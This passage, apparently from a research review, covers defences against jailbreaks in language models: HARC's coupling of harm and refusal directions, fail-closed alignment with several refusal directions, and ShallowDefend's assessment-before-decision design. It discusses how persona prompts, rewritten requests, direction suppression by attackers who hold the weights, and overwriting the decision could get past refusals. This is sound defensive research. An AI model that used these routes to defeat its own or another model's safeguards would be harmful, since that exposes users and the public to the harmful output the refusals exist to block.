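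HARC reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues report that the trained models also refused fewer harmless requests than the originals, so greater overall caution is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The cause of this result is less clear. After training, persona prompts and rewritten requests both activated the two directions in Llama much as plain harmful requests did. This restored the refusal signal that had been missing for persona prompts, as the explanation predicts. But rewritten requests had lacked the harm signal, so training must also have improved the model's recognition of harm. The explicit refusals in the training data may also have contributed. Comparing HARC with a model trained on those refusals alone would isolate the effect of the coupling.

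The study covers attackers who can send prompts and adapt them to the model's replies, but not those with access to the model's weights. An attacker with the weights could search for prompts that suppress both directions at once, which would be a harder test of the method.

Fail-closed alignment, a method from February 2026, trains a model to use several refusal directions so that refusal does not depend on any one of them. Prompt attacks still suppress some of these directions by 10% to 58%. The others give more protection if the directions fail independently. If an attack had a 30% chance of disabling each of three directions independently, it would disable all three only 2.7% of the time. If a single change early in the network weakened all three, the attack could disable them all up to 30% of the time. Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions can still affect each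 other in later layers, which is a reason not to assume independence.

### Moving the decision

ShallowDefend, the October 2026 method by Ma and colleagues, still allows a few tokens to determine the rest of a response, but those tokens state a decision that follows an assessment of the user's intent.

For this kind of model, overwriting a decision to refuse with one to comply is the equivalent of prefilling. If the reply follows the decision, the overwrite should produce a harmful answer, even after an assessment that correctly identified the harm. That result would mean that alignment was still shallow, with the critical tokens in a new position. If the model refused instead, it would mean that the assessment still influenced the reply independently of the decision.

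Someone who can only write prompts cannot overwrite the model's decision. They would have to cause the model to misjudge the request, or get it to decide contrary to its own assessment. Making a cooperative first word more likely would no longer be enough, because the assessment comes before the decision. The defence could therefore stop jailbreaks that rely on a cooperative opening, but it would offer less protection against prompts that hide the harm from the model. The model would also remain vulnerable to anyone who controls its output.
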